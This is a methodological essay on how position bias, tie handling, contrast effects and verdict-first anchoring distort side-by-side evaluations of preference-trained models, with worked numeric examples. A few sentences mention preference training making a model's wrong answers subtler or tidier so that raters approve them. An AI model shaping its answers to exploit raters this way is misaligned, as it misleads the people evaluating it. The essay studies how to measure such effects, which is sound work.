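Position bias is much better documented in language models that act as judges, and it is often large. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, averaged over five criteria. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that position decided between 8% and 84% of a judge's choices, with a median of 40%. In a test of 29 questions, *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 59%, though the second figure is consistent with chance.

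The direction of the bias can vary even between judges with the same name. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that ChatGPT favoured the second answer. In Koo and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT chose the answer shown first in both orders for 38% of pairs, and the answer shown second in both orders for only 3%. None of these figures can be used as a human q, but they matter for the many published win rates that come from model judges.

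### Close pairs, long answers and ranked lists

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias as a judge was stronger when two models performed similarly and could almost disappear when one was much better. The bias was also stronger on open questions, such as writing tasks. There is a hint that people, too, are more biased when the answers are close in quality. In Wang and colleagues' data, 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point lead came from pairs where annotators found it only "slightly better".

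Long answers could have a similar effect, because a rater with three minutes may not finish the second one. Preference training often makes answers longer, so position could matter more in comparisons of newer models, though no one seems to have measured this directly in people.

If q varies between pairs, correcting them all with the same q can give the wrong win rate. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with w = 0.90 and q = 0.05, and half are hard, with w = 0.60 and q = 0.35. The true win rate is 75% and the observed one is 72%. Correcting with the average q of 0.20 gives 78%, which is too high.

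Position bias also makes raters look worse at recognizing correct answers. Suppose that when only one answer in a pair is correct, raters would pick it 78% of the time on the merits. If position decides 20% of their choices (q = 0.20) and the order is balanced, they pick it 72% of the time. If preference training has made a model's errors subtler, these pairs become harder to judge and q may rise. Raters would then choose more wrong answers even if the model's answers were no more persuasive.

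The problem can be worse when raters rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's labelers did with four to nine. If a rater carefully picks the best three of nine answers and leaves the other six in the order they appeared, 15 of the 36 pairs in that ranking reflect only the starting order. Randomizing the starting order makes the results of those 15 pairs random, so they no longer favour either model, but they still dilute the overall result.

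Koo and colleagues had language models rank four answers shown in random order. ChatGPT ranked the first answer shown as the best 32% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and Alpaca, a smaller model, did so every time. There seems to be no comparable figure for people.

### Ties

With hard pairs, studies must also decide what raters should do when they see no difference. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators had to choose one response or reject both as invalid. Forcing a choice may make raters read more carefully, but it may also lead undecided raters to choose by position.

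How researchers count ties can change a win rate as much as answer order does. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the preference-trained model wins 45, loses 25 and ties 30.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | After model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 64% |
| Half a win for each model | 60% |
| Counted as failures to win | 45% |
| Forced choice by position, balanced order | 60% |
| Forced choice by position, after model always in the favoured place | 75% |

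If each model's answer is shown first equally often, forcing raters to choose gives the same result on average as allowing ties and splitting them evenly. But it hides the number of ties, so a reader can't tell how many choices reflect real preferences.

Wang and colleagues report some evidence that forced choices contain real information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. But the researchers averaged the three most similar choices for each pair, which can itself create consistency. If five annotators randomly choose one response or the other as "slightly better", at least three must agree, so the average always shows a preference. With three annotators, all three agree 25% of the time. Some of the 45.5% may therefore reflect chance or a shared tendency to favour the response shown in one position.

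### How answers change each other's appearance

Showing two answers on one screen also creates a contrast effect. A mediocre answer looks better beside a weak one, and the weak one looks worse. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because the two answers still appear together.

A simple model shows how this could exaggerate a difference. Suppose a rater would give one answer 4 out of 10 and another 2 out of 10 if each appeared alone. Side by side, each score moves away from its neighbour's by a fraction k of the gap between them. If k is one half, the scores become 5 and 1. In general, the gap grows by a factor of

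1 + 2k

so here it doubles. If the rater approves anything that scores 5 or more, the first answer passes only because of its neighbour.

If raters judge both answers at once, a tidy wrong answer from the after model may seem correct beside a clumsy one from the before model. Researchers studying exploitation could then record a rise in the false positive rate that would not appear if raters saw one answer at a time, as Wen and colleagues' raters did.

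A win rate can also exaggerate a difference without any contrast effect. If every answer from the preference-trained model is very slightly clearer, and raters always notice, that model wins 100% of comparisons, even though single-answer ratings might rise by only a tenth of a point and approval might not change at all.

The two formats can even produce opposite rankings. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher score on a numerical scale. Side-by-side display also has an advantage, because a rater who sees two answers with different dates can tell that at least one is wrong, while a rater who sees a confident false date alone gets no such warning. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could randomly assign raters to see the same answers either alone or in pairs and compare the false positive rates.

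### Verdict first or reasoning first

Order also matters within an answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the published example opened with the model's choice and then argued for it. A rater who reads the choice first may treat the rest as support for it, especially with only three minutes. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first information a person receives. If the reasoning comes first, the rater may notice a faulty step before knowing the conclusion. But stating the choice first could also help, because the rater knows at once what to check.

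The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' debates. In some, the researchers tried to encourage anchoring by changing where one side's argument presented its information. People's choices shifted 9.2 percentage points towards that side, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so there may have been no effect. The researchers kept only debates in which the change swayed at least one of six model judges, which probably favoured stronger examples. They also rearranged evidence within a debate, rather than moving a verdict from the end of an answer to the beginning.

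Preference training could change where a model puts its conclusion. If the conclusion comes last before training and first afterward, a difference in raters' approval may partly reflect that order. Researchers can test this by moving the conclusion within finished answers and assigning the two versions to raters at random. Asking the model to write in a different order would be a poorer test, because reasoning before choosing can change which answer it gives.

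### What a study should report

A side-by-side study should report at least how it randomized the order, each model's win rate in each position, and how it counted ties. The description of the randomization should include whether researchers balanced the order exactly or drew it at random for each comparison, and whether any rater saw a pair in both orders.

Motwani and colleagues randomized the order of the stories, which keeps position bias from consistently favoring one model in their 70.5% win rate, but they don't report the win rate by position or explain how they handled ties. If position alone decided 7% of the comparisons, the win rate without position bias would be 72%, and if it decided 20%, the win rate would be about 76%.

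Even the breakdown by position can miss a modest bias. With 500 independent comparisons, half in each order, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 4 points. A q of 0.07 would often go undetected at that sample size, though it would lower a true win rate of 70% by less than 2 points.
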